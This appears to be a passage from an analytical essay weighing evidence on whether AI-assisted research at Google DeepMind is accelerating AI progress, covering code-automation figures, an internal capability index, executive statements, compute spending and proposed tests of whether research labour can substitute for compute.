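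The Russian technology site iXBT gives figures from Google's report in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of Google's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human work. The share of code submissions that staff left entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. An internal index based on 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before. Argon scored above the trend, and Google attributed this to more investment and compute.

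The index rose 30% faster than before, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is weak evidence either way, because a real acceleration of that size could easily fail to show up in about six months of data. The slow spread of full automation is more informative, because if people have to work on seven out of eight changes, their time can still limit the speed of the whole process.

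In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had succeeded Hassabis, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in both the quality of the company's recent models and the speed of their release, but he didn't claim that the process ran on its own (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in the five weeks after 13 October.

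Both accounts can be true. AI may have helped the company finish and release models sooner without changing the long-term trend in capability. Also, three of the four models came out after the safety report's measurements. But Kavukcuoglu's claim came without figures, and compute was growing at the same time. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, notes that Google's parent company, Alphabet, expected to spend about $205 billion in 2026 and had raised its forecast in July.

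Google also has a financial reason to emphasise self-improvement. In August, according to The Next Web, DeepMind's chief strategy officer called self-improvement a key part of the case for investing in AI and admitted that current revenue didn't justify the spending. The October report deserves more weight because it includes measurements, though it draws partly on a survey of just 12 senior staff.

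### What each side should expect to see

The clearest test would be a slowdown in compute growth, which could come as early as 2027 because of the limit Epoch AI estimates on the length of training runs. If software alone can drive progress, capability should keep rising at its present rate or faster, with efficiency improving about sixfold a year if compute grows only 2.5-fold. If gains need larger models, capability growth should slow by more than the missing compute alone would explain, because researchers would also have fewer large experiments to learn from.

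Early signs could show whether small experiments are enough. If they are, methods that AI agents discover in small runs should keep working at full scale, and new models should need fewer large trial runs before release. If they aren't, many of those methods should fail when developers scale them up, as Anthropic's did in its one production trial.

How laboratories divide their chips is another clue to whether research labour can substitute for compute, because chips that run AI researchers can't run experiments at the same time. If labour and compute are close substitutes, companies should keep moving chips to the AI researchers, as OpenAI did in the first half of 2026. If they are strict complements, that shift should soon stop, with most research compute still going to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of their budgets companies spend running models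 for research.

They also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If researchers and compute were strict complements, doubling only one would add nothing. But answers of around 40% would fit an elasticity of substitution above or below 1, so the survey could reveal an immediate bottleneck but not one that would appear only after labour had grown a thousandfold.
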